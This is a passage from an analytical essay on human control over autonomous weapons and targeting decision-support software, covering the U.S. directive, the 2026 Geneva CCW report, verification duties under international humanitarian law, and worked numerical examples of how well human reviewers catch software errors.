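Their objection gets stronger with every minute between activation and attack. If buses in the area travel at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives one minute after launch, only buses within about 670 metres of the target could reach it in time, and a planner can check the roads that far out. The Harpy NG can patrol for nine hours, during which a bus could come from 360 kilometres away, and no planner can rule that out. The Dutch view is therefore reasonable for short flights, where Amoroso and Tamburrini almost agree with it, but poor for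 long patrols over places where people live.

The Dutch advisers later pressed for stricter international rules. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), AIV and CAVV urged the Netherlands to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of semi-autonomous ones. In its response, the Dutch government noted that states still disagreed about what "meaningful human control" means.

### No autonomy at all

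Others find Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions too permissive. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, holds that a human must make both the decision to kill and the legal judgment behind it in real time. He also holds that the weapon must be unable to proceed without the operator's authorization, and that the operator must monitor it and be able to abort.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a uniform ban on autonomy would outlaw defences that hardly anyone considers wrong, such as Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells or missiles. A former U.S. Navy pilot and professor of robotics writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a threat and react. Choosing each target would take far longer.

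The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Chengeta's conditions concern decisions to kill, and a gun that fires at missiles kills nobody if it works as intended. If his rule covers only weapons that attack people, it doesn't apply to these defences. Both his rule and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would still bar any weapon that attacks people unless an operator stops it.

### Human judgement as a source of error

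CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, provides the most awkward evidence for anyone who relies on human judgement. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases the soldiers aimed at civilians they mistook for fighters, rather than hitting civilians near a real target.

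In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Fighters had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and had attacked from near that spot in the past. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack. The four were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass in them. The attack killed one girl and wounded others.

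The soldiers in Kunar did almost exactly what Sharkey warns about. They turned a few fragments into a story about an ambush and did not look for what was missing. Yet they were at level 1 on the five-level scale, with no computer suggesting anything to them. A person who finds and selects a target alone can therefore fall into the same habits as one who approves a machine's proposal.

More time does not always help either. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours in Uruzgan province. The crew believed the vehicles carried fighters on their way to attack American troops, although the vehicles had moved away from the troops, to a distance of 12 kilometres, and had stopped so that the passengers could pray. Analysts watching the same video elsewhere reported seeing children to the drone crew, but the troops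 on the ground, who had to decide on the attack, were never told. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

CNA concludes that a person at the trigger is not enough and that forces should move judgement to an earlier stage. The international force in Afghanistan began doing this in 2009. Planners looked for ways to avoid using heavy weapons, such as placing snipers in advance. Staff studied normal civilian life in an area so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake farming for preparations for an attack. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. It made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

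CNA also warns against judging a weapon by its equipment. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames the way forces used them, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. It wants diplomats to ask how often a weapon hits the wrong people instead of how much control a person has. It suggests that the law might require states to use autonomous weapons if they turned out to endanger civilians less than soldiers do.

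These findings do not show that a machine would have done better. About half of the casualties came from misidentification, but that figure does not measure how often soldiers judged correctly. No one gave a program the same pictures, and one trained on images of armed men might well have labelled the sickles as weapons.

The findings also fit the default better than they seem to, because Levels 1 and 2 require a person to choose the target but let staff do so in advance, during calm planning. A late human check is still useful. In Uruzgan, people made the original mistake, but the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women, running from the vehicles. The planners had not seen this, and the pilots' decision to stop kept the mistake from becoming worse.

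The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows what can happen when early judgement goes wrong. The United States mistook the embassy for a Yugoslav supply warehouse, and an American aircraft bombed it. Technology and Society recounts that the target was a stationary building and that the attack should have involved little uncertainty. But the CIA had supplied the wrong location, partly because of faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the error. Three journalists died. The former pilot still thinks that people exercise the most meaningful control when they approve targets in advance, and would accept autonomous weapons only after tests proved them better than people. In 2019 the pilot wrote that engineers did not yet know how to test for such errors. Until they do, CNA's comparison of casualty rates would have to rely on records from wars in which civilians had already died.

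### Whether a list is good enough

Amoroso and Tamburrini include both levels 1 and 2 in the default, but they do not argue separately in either of their two papers that a person choosing from a program's list fills all three roles. A person given a poor list may fill none of them.

Suppose vehicle 17 is a bus, but the program has listed it as "troop carrier, 0.9" with a small, blurred image, and the commander picks it from the twelve. As a fail-safe actor, she can't catch the error, because nothing in the list contradicts it. She also can't weigh the harm to people nearby if the program shows each vehicle cut out of its surroundings. As an accountability attractor, she did choose the target, but she can truthfully say that she didn't know it was a bus and had no way to find out. The user of a level 5 weapon has the same defence. As a moral agent, she made a decision, but it was about a row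 in a table, and nothing in that row prompted her to think of the passengers as people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would answer that they also demand software whose reasoning people can follow. In 2021 they explained this demand mainly in terms of the power to approve at level 3 and to veto at level 4, but a person choosing from a list needs such software just as much. The demand is also hard to meet. In 2019 they conceded that it was difficult, with existing technology, to make the more advanced systems understandable enough for meaningful control.

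Their rule about learning makes the problem more serious. They treat learned decision-making as a reason to move a weapon up to level 1 or 2, because its behaviour is hard to predict. At level 2, however, the unpredictable program may draw up the list of targets. The weapon can no longer attack unprompted, but the same program still determines which vehicles the commander considers. Their own reasoning therefore supports level 1 when a learned program would draw up the list.

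Humans can also be given bad information at level 1. In Uruzgan, the troops on the ground relied on the drone crew's reports, which left out the children. A program that shows its images and marks uncertain cases may give a commander a better basis for her choice than a tired officer reporting by radio. A treaty that allowed only level 1 would forbid such helpful programs along with the harmful ones.

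So level 2 belongs in the default only if the commander can see the original images and the surroundings of each target, go back to the full picture, take enough time over each choice, and reject every target without having to justify it. Sharkey's cautious "could be acceptable" leaves room for such conditions. If the default allowed any list of alternatives, an army could comply with the rule even when its commander had no way to recognise that a listed target was a bus.

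## What military directives, the Geneva talks and the law of war say

The main official texts do not adopt Amoroso and Tamburrini's default. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the report that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 both draw their most important line between levels 3 and 4. They therefore treat a commander who picks four vehicles from a list much like one who approves a single vehicle. The law of war applies at all five levels without drawing such a line, and it requires the people who plan or order an attack to check its target.

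### The American directive

The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It sorts weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so whatever it reserves to the operator is reserved to a human. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also select and engage targets by itself, but it must be designed to let people end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

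Level 5 weapons are therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, and level 4 weapons are operator-supervised. The directive is stricter about level 4 than Amoroso and Tamburrini's definition, because a supervisor who can intervene only after the harm is done would not satisfy the directive.

Software that proposes targets falls under the directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons. The directive lets such a weapon find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A program that shows the commander twelve of the forty vehicles on the road is cueing potential targets. Ranking is less clear, because the directive refers to prioritising targets that are already selected, as when a program puts the commander's four choices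 in order. A program that ranks all forty vehicles before she has chosen any does something different, though the Pentagon would probably treat it as another form of cueing.

The directive does not require the program to offer alternatives. If a program offers only vehicle 17 and the commander approves it, an official can say that she selected the target by approving it, even though the five-level scale would count this as the program's selection. The semi-autonomous category therefore covers levels 1 to 3. An army could move its commanders from choosing among twelve vehicles to approving one at a time without changing the weapon's classification under the directive.

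The classification matters because an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The second exemption is close to the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow at level 4. Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify which level is appropriate for what. It does specify that if a drone loses its radio link, a semi-autonomous weapon on board must not attack a target that no authorised operator had selected. This rule keeps a lost link from turning a level 2 attack into a level 5 one.

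The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply at all to a program that runs at headquarters. Suppose the program sends a list of suggested targets to officers, who choose one and telephone an air base to order a strike. The aircraft and its bombs are a weapon system, but the program is not physically connected to them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stressed in its March update that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Congress has mostly asked for information. It requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

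The definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense new orders in this field. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, starts from that memorandum and argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would cover some headquarters programs. It would apply more easily at level 3 than at level 2, where the program lists vehicles and an officer selects the targets.

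### The dispute over "identify"

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons they consider indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. A group of governmental experts does the detailed work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and revised a draft, the "rolling text", as states commented.

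His 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that whether to add "identify" became one of the most debated issues of the September session.

The addition matters, even though a weapon can hardly select a target without first recognising it. A weapon would meet the definition only if it performed all three tasks without human intervention, and people always do part of the identifying. For example, if a missile patrols a road and attacks anything shaped like a rocket launcher, somebody chose launchers as the type of target, loaded their shape into the missile and set how close a match must be. If that counts as human intervention in identification, the missile is not an autonomous weapon.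 A treaty with that definition would then cover almost no weapons, because a person has to tell every such weapon what to look for.

*Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at West Point, accepts the premise that people perform some identification tasks before launch, but draws a different conclusion. It argues that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automatic, so states should stop arguing over the list of verbs in the definition and establish which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine. This is also a better question for decision-support systems. Asking it at level 2 would identify the person who set the threshold for adding a vehicle to the commander's list, whom a definition based on verbs leaves out.

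According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair of the Geneva talks put "identify" back beside "select and engage" in the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems and added a new subparagraph. In the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that subparagraph says a weapon stays within the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The definition therefore covers a missile that patrols for targets shaped like a launcher, regardless of who loaded that shape.

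### What states agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Paragraph 25 gives what diplomats call a characterisation, a working description that leaves room for a later definition. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), it covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and use force against a target without human intervention.

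The paragraph also covers what people decide beforehand. A weapon can still fit the description if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have determined the specific target or group of targets. This second condition excludes ordinary fire-and-forget missiles.

The scope of that exception depends on where the word "specific" goes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records states arguing over its position during part of the last week. Bangladesh feared that a "specific group of targets" could mean a category, such as the launchers in one valley, from which the weapon would pick out individual vehicles. It preferred a "group of specific targets", which would mean that a person had determined each one. Panama and Colombia also preferred that order and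 credited the suggestion to the Red Cross. Spain and South Korea thought moving the word was unnecessary.

Ireland made the more basic objection that the longer and further a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. It backed a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini had made much the same point against the Dutch idea of control at the planning stage.

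The chair kept "specific group of targets" and explained the phrase before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, it refers to a grouping that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they determine only a category and the system works out which objects in it to attack, the description still covers the weapon. His explanation sets no limit on time or distance, so it does not answer Ireland's objection.

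This works well for a missile fired at three tanks that an operator can see on camera, because the operator has determined the group. For a munition that patrols for hours looking for any enemy radar, the operator has specified only a category. The hard case is a group that software has put together. Suppose a program lists twelve vehicles, the commander accepts the whole list with one touch, and twelve missiles divide the targets among themselves. She has authorised an attack on a definite group, but she didn't determine which vehicles were in it. If "themselves determined" means that personnel must have examined the vehicles, the missiles are autonomous weapons. If accepting the list is enough, the missiles fall outside the description even though a program selected the targets. The chair's example of a formation that personnel identified favours the stricter reading, though he did not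 mention software.

He also recorded that what a weapon can do determines whether it falls within the description, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A drone that can find and attack vehicles by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon even when its pilot picks every target.

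The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends partly on intention, so the same drone can fall into different categories under the two texts. If the drone's maker locks its autonomous mode, an American official could call it semi-autonomous because it is intended to attack only what an operator selects. Under the Geneva text, its status would depend on whether the lock removes the autonomous capability or only leaves it unused. A lock that a technician can lift by changing a setting looks more like leaving the capability unused.

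The two understandings do not fit together perfectly, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on how it is used in a particular attack. Brimstone, the British missile that can search an area for vehicles of a given type, is an autonomous weapon by its capability. But if the operator has identified three particular tanks and drawn the search box around them, he has determined a specific group, and the exception seems to apply to that attack. The chair told states to read the two sentences together and consistently, but that doesn't settle which prevails here.

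### What the report requires of people

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states in May 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement earlier. The December draft took the more flexible position, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It suggested ways to achieve this, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself.

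The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas of this kind, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that in the final week the United States sought more flexibility in the passages on human judgement. The adopted report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but the United States, Russia and others had other passages cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deleted references, which covered design and development, ethical considerations, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

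The loss of explainability matters most to people who must judge a machine's output. A commander who cannot find out why the software put vehicle 17 on her target list has little basis for judging whether it belongs there.

Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations, which show that the wording is open to different readings. Its delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Other states do not have to accept this reading, but no court will rule on it because the report is not binding.

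### Levels 2 and 3

The table compares the two texts for a weapon that can work only at the level shown.

| Level | American directive | Senior approval in the United States | Geneva description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full human control | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive | No | Outside |
| 2. Machine suggests, human chooses | Semi-autonomous | No | Outside |
| 3. Human approval | Semi-autonomous | No | Outside |
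| 4. Supervised autonomy | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for defence against objects | Inside |
| 5. Full autonomy | Autonomous | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Inside |

At levels 2 and 3 a person has to intervene before the attack, so the Geneva report's safeguards don't apply unless the weapon could also attack without her. The report doesn't specify how long she must have to decide, whether she must see the original image, or how many targets a program may propose in an hour. The December draft asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. That request covers a level 4 supervisor who trusts the machine too much to press "abort", but not a commander at level 2 or 3, whose whole task is to judge a machine's advice.

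The gap is understandable, because the talks began as an attempt to stop machines from attacking people without human involvement. A definition wide enough to cover every program that ranks targets might also have covered maps, databases and much of a modern headquarters, and fewer states would have agreed to it. But the narrower definition lets a government satisfy most of the Geneva text by adding an approval button, provided that the attack cannot go ahead until someone presses it and that nobody can switch this requirement off.

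The next round of talks may not close the gap. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, states gave a group of governmental experts until 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Red Cross regretted that states had not given a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to one remained open. Even a strong treaty would not cover most decision-support systems if it kept the description in paragraph 25.

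### Checking a suggested target

Until states agree on something more specific, general rules govern a commander who accepts a program's suggestion. The most important is in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, not civilians or specially protected objects such as hospitals. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the American armed forces recognise a duty to take feasible precautions.

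The duty to verify targets falls on people. A program can supply information that helps them do so, but it cannot verify a target in the legal sense. At level 2, the commander decides on the attack and must therefore verify the target or rely on staff who have done so.

Another protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, on incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A check can therefore be required in one attack but not in another. If the commander has an hour before vehicle 17 can move and a drone is free, she should send the drone for a closer look. If vehicle 17 is raising its launch tube towards a town, she may have forty seconds, and checking the existing image may be all that is feasible. If the only drone is protecting troops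 under fire, the law does not automatically oblige her to divert it.

A score of 0.9 beside the vehicle is not enough to meet the duty, because it measures how closely the vehicle resembles a target, not whether an attack would be lawful. Looking at the image that produced the score is better, because she may notice rows of windows that show the vehicle is a bus. An independent source, such as an intercepted radio message, is better still. Two alerts from the same camera count as one piece of evidence, even if they come from different programs.

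What a commander must do also depends on what she knows about the software. Suppose she knows from tests that the program often labels buses as troop carriers at dusk. Accepting that label at dusk without checking it would be hard to defend if she had time to check. If nobody ran such tests, or her superiors kept the results from her, she may have a good excuse, but the people who introduced the software have a weaker one. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. By that reasoning, testing the program and training its users are part of verification, and an army must do both well before the program is used in an attack.

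The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about his status, but it gives no percentage, so they must judge how much doubt is enough. A program's score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a ten per cent chance of error, since the score may not match how often the program is right. Even a well-calibrated score would not show how much doubt the law permits.

Haste is an even greater problem when the army itself has caused it. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025) argue that the speed and scale of such software can erode the human judgement on which compliance with the law depends. If a program produces hundreds of candidates a day and the commander wants all of them attacked, her staff will have little time to check each one. She could say that longer checks were not feasible, which is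 plausible when enemy rockets are about to fall. That defence is weak when the targets are warehouses that will still be there tomorrow, because she set the pace herself and could have chosen to attack fewer targets.

People must also call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so their duty continues after they choose a target. A commander who picks vehicle 17 and moves straight on to the next list may not see the passengers getting out. Somebody has to keep watching the target if feasible, and this takes just as long when software has sped up the choice.

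Software can also help an army meet its duty to take precautions to protect civilians. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), which treats decision support separately from autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that better and faster information about where civilians are could help commanders spare them, particularly in cities. The same tools could lead to worse decisions if their output is wrong, biased or impossible to explain, so the Red Cross wants them to support human decision-makers, not replace them. If an army has a program that reliably finds schools near a target, not using it could be a failure to take a feasible precaution.

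### Who answers for a wrong list

A mistaken attack is not necessarily a crime. A commander who took reasonable care and honestly believed that a bus was a troop carrier has probably committed no war crime, even if the attack killed civilians. The law is less certain if she knew that the software's target list was unreliable and accepted it anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its *Galić* judgment that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether the International Criminal Court would follow that judgment.

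The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how a tribunal may treat people who act on a faulty target list. The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to pursue senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million to China for the building.

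A commander given a wrong target list by a program could make the same defence as NATO's leaders. That defence would be weaker if testing had already revealed that kind of error. The CIA made a single mistake, but a program may repeatedly mislabel a certain kind of vehicle, and each further attack makes it harder to claim that the error was a surprise.

Others may share the blame. An officer who lowered the program's threshold to lengthen the list, or a superior who gave her staff ten seconds for each target, may count as having planned the attack. The engineer who trained the program two years earlier is harder to hold responsible, because she planned no particular attack. The state remains responsible in any case for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation where it has broken the law, so victims can, at least in principle, claim against it.

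### Whether the software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. A missile clearly needs a review, but it is much less clear whether a program that only draws up lists of targets needs one.

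One argument against a legal review is that the program does not itself injure anyone. Maps, binoculars and weather forecasts also influence what an army attacks, but lawyers do not review them as weapons. Another is that a state required to review all the software at its headquarters would review most of it badly.

The argument for a review rests on the words "means or method". An army that attacks whatever passes a program's threshold has adopted a method of choosing targets, even if its weapons are old. A review of the weapon alone will not cover that method. Suppose lawyers approved a missile when the program listed only vehicles that scored above 0.9, and an officer then lowers the threshold to 0.7. The risk to civilians grows even though the missile is the same.

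The argument for a review is stronger when a program names a particular person or object as a target, as at levels 2 and 3, than when it produces a weather forecast. Reviewers would need to know how often the program is wrong and under which conditions, what the user sees, and how much time the planned procedure allows. They would also need to repeat the review after significant changes. The December draft in Geneva recommended a new review when changes significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The same rule would suit a program that learns from new data every month, although the draft didn't extend it to decision support.

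Legal reviewers would seldom have grounds to reject a target-listing program outright, because most such programs can be used lawfully by somebody who checks their output. Reviewers would be most useful in setting conditions, such as requiring the commander to see the original image. States do not have to publish their reviews, and outsiders could rarely tell whether an army had set such conditions or followed them.

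### The case for leaving the law as it is

Russia considers the present law sufficient. At the preparatory talks in September 2026, its delegate said that the law of war applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The United States also prefers national guidelines to a binding treaty, though its stated reasons have varied.

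Nobody in Geneva disputes that the existing law applies. The experts put that first among the guiding principles they agreed on in 2019, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) still refers to those principles. The general rules have an advantage for decision support. The duty to verify covers a commander with a list of twelve targets, one with a single proposal and one with binoculars, and a government cannot escape it by renaming its software. A detailed rule, such as a minimum of five minutes for each target, would be pointless for a warehouse and could be fatal when a rocket is about to be launched.

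Austria's delegate answered that without common rules each country would develop its own approach and interpretation, which could undermine the law. This is the stronger argument for levels 2 and 3. "Feasible" is a sensible standard for judging one commander's decision after an attack, but it gives much less guidance to an official deciding beforehand what every commander's screen should show. One army might require its officers to open the original image while another lets them accept a score, and both could claim to do everything feasible. A common rule that commanders must be able to see the evidence behind each suggestion would still let them act quickly in an emergency, and an inspector could check compliance before anyone fired.

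## What a human check can and cannot catch, in numbers

A commander who can see the evidence behind each suggestion may still miss many of the program's mistakes. The worked examples below use hypothetical figures to show how much her check helps under different conditions. Real error rates could be much better or worse.

### Careful and deferring checkers

Suppose a program lists 1,000 candidate targets, and 100 of them are wrong, meaning they are buses, civilian cars or other things that nobody may lawfully attack. If the army attacked everything on the list, 10% of its attacks would be wrong.

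A careful checker catches 80% of the wrong candidates and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. She removes 80 of the 100 wrong candidates and 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 875 attacks, of which 20 are wrong, or 2.3%.

A deferring checker usually accepts what the program proposes. He catches only 20% of the wrong candidates and rejects 1% of the right ones, so he approves 971 attacks, of which 80, or 8.2%, are wrong. Formally, the two procedures are identical, because a person approves every attack in both. His high approval rate does not prove that he was careless, because the careful checker would have approved about 94% of the list if only ten candidates had been wrong.

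More accurate software can still lead to more wrong attacks if it also suggests more targets. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output where mistakes do serious harm, gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if a list grows from 1,000 candidates with 10% wrong to 3,000 with 5% wrong, the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 150, and the careful checker, who catches 80% of them, lets 30 through instead of 20. The paper adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare things. If the checker catches only 70% of the mistakes because they are rarer, 45 get through.

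### When the checker runs out of time

Suppose the careful checker reaches only 400 of the 1,000 candidates, with the usual proportion of mistakes among them. She approves 350, of which 8 are wrong. The 600 she doesn't reach are dropped at level 3 but attacked at level 4, and 60 of those 600 are wrong.

| Arrangement | Attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong | Real targets not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
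| No check | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Careful checker, whole list | 875 | 20 | 2.3% | 45 |
| Deferring checker, whole list | 971 | 80 | 8.2% | 9 |
| Careful checker reaches 400, level 3 | 350 | 8 | 2.3% | 558 |
| Careful checker reaches 400, level 4 | 950 | 68 | 7.2% | 18 |

The program and the checker each perform the same in the last two rows, yet level 4 produces more than eight times as many wrong attacks as level 3. If W is the number of wrong candidates, r the share of the list she reaches and c the share of mistakes she catches in the part she reaches, the number of wrong attacks is W × r × (1 − c) at level 3 and W × (1 − r × c) at level 4. As she reaches less of the list, wrong attacks fall towards zero at level 3 and rise towards W at level 4.

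At Level 3, 558 real targets escape. If some of them are rocket launchers aimed at a town, the delay may also lead to civilian deaths. Her superiors will probably press her to work faster.

Twenty reviewers who each work ten hours without breaks have 12,000 minutes between them. That gives them 12 minutes for each of 1,000 candidates, but only 2.4 minutes for each of 5,000. The army would need 100 reviewers to spend 12 minutes on each of the 5,000. If two of the twenty reviewers must examine every candidate, each has 6 minutes per candidate for 1,000 candidates and 1.2 minutes for 5,000.

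Suppose a careful check takes 12 minutes, and a reviewer with only 2.4 minutes defers as heavily as the second checker above. The list of 5,000 candidates contains 500 mistakes. At level 3, the reviewers can check 1,000 candidates carefully and let the rest lapse, which gives 875 attacks with 20 wrong. In the same time, they can hurry through the whole list, which gives 4,855 attacks with 400 wrong. At level 4, they can check 1,000 carefully while the other 4,000 attacks go ahead, which gives 4,875 attacks with 420 wrong. Level 3 therefore protects civilians much better than level 4 when reviewers take their time, but only slightly better when they hurry.

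### Picking a few from many

At level 2 the reviewers can choose which candidates to study instead of working through the whole list. If the commander wants only fifty attacks, her twenty reviewers can pick 100 candidates and study each for two hours. The result then depends heavily on which 100 they pick.

Reviewers will probably start at the top of the list. Suppose the program ranks candidates mainly by military value, and its top 100 include 20 mistakes because it is poor at recognising rare, valuable launchers. After a careful check, 80 candidates remain, of which 4 are wrong, or 5%. If the program instead ranks by confidence and its top 100 include only 5 mistakes, the same check leaves about 91, of which one is wrong. The second list is safer, but it may consist mostly of supply trucks that the commander has little reason to attack.

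Reviewing the program's list cannot reveal what the program left out, no matter how long the review takes. These omissions can harm civilians as well as the military plan. For example, the program may list a launcher parked beside a clinic and miss another in an empty field. The commander may judge an attack on the first launcher acceptable because she doesn't know she could have attacked the second instead.

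One remedy is to also search some of the unlisted objects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar remedy for payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review made the result less dependent on the AI because it could find errors in unflagged cases. A targeting staff could similarly search part of the road without the program, though this takes reviewers away from the list.

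A short list can still help the person who chooses from it. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that ranks a set of items and shows a person only the top few. The person can choose only from these, using her own ranking. The aim is to pick the best item, but both rankings contain errors.

For example, a program and a commander might each rank three vehicles, where the best target is a launcher, followed by a supply truck and then an empty lorry. In one of the paper's models, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of items it puts in the wrong order. If each such pair halves the probability, the program and the commander, working separately, would each put the launcher first 57% of the time. If the program shows the commander only its top two, she never sees the launcher in the 14% of cases where the program ranks it last.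 She has a chance to correct the mistake in the 29% of cases where the program ranks it second.

If the commander's errors are independent of the program's, she picks the launcher 60% of the time, slightly better than either could alone. If she treats the program's order as the true one and adds errors of her own, she picks it only 48% of the time. Donahue and colleagues found that such anchoring always made the joint result worse in their model. It might therefore help to show her the listed vehicles in random order and reveal the scores only after she has made a first choice.

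The model leaves out much of what matters in war. It counts every choice except the best as a failure, so picking a supply truck is as bad as picking a bus. But the general idea has some experimental support. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that in certain tasks people decided more accurately when they could choose only from a machine's proposed set, although research on human oversight overall has produced mixed results.

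### Seeing the same picture

The careful checker above is assumed to catch 80% of wrong candidates regardless of why they are wrong, but in practice the catch rate depends heavily on the reason. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 wrong cases the program misread a clear image, such as one of a bus with its windows visible. In the other 60, the image itself is misleading because dusk hides the windows or a tarpaulin covers the load.

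The checker looks at the same images as the program. She catches 36 of its 40 clear mistakes but only 3 of its 60 misleading ones, so 61 get through instead of 20. If she still rejects 5% of the correct candidates, 6.7% of the attacks she approves are wrong. She is as attentive as before, and another ten minutes with the same image would not help her much.

A second checker helps less than one might expect. If two people each caught 80% of mistakes independently, only 4 of the 100 mistakes would get past both. But if both look at the same misleading pictures, most of the 60 that get past the first will also get past the second. Sending a drone to look from another angle would help more, because the bus may be obvious from there.

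People and software with different skills can still fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who use language models, cites breast cancer screening, where lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. It proposes an audit that records how often the clinician and the model fail on the same case, which cannot be calculated from their separate accuracy rates. The proposal is conceptual, and such an audit needs a reliable way to establish the right answer. An army could run one on a test range, where it knows what each vehicle is, but in combat it may never find out what it hit.

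### Measuring the person's share

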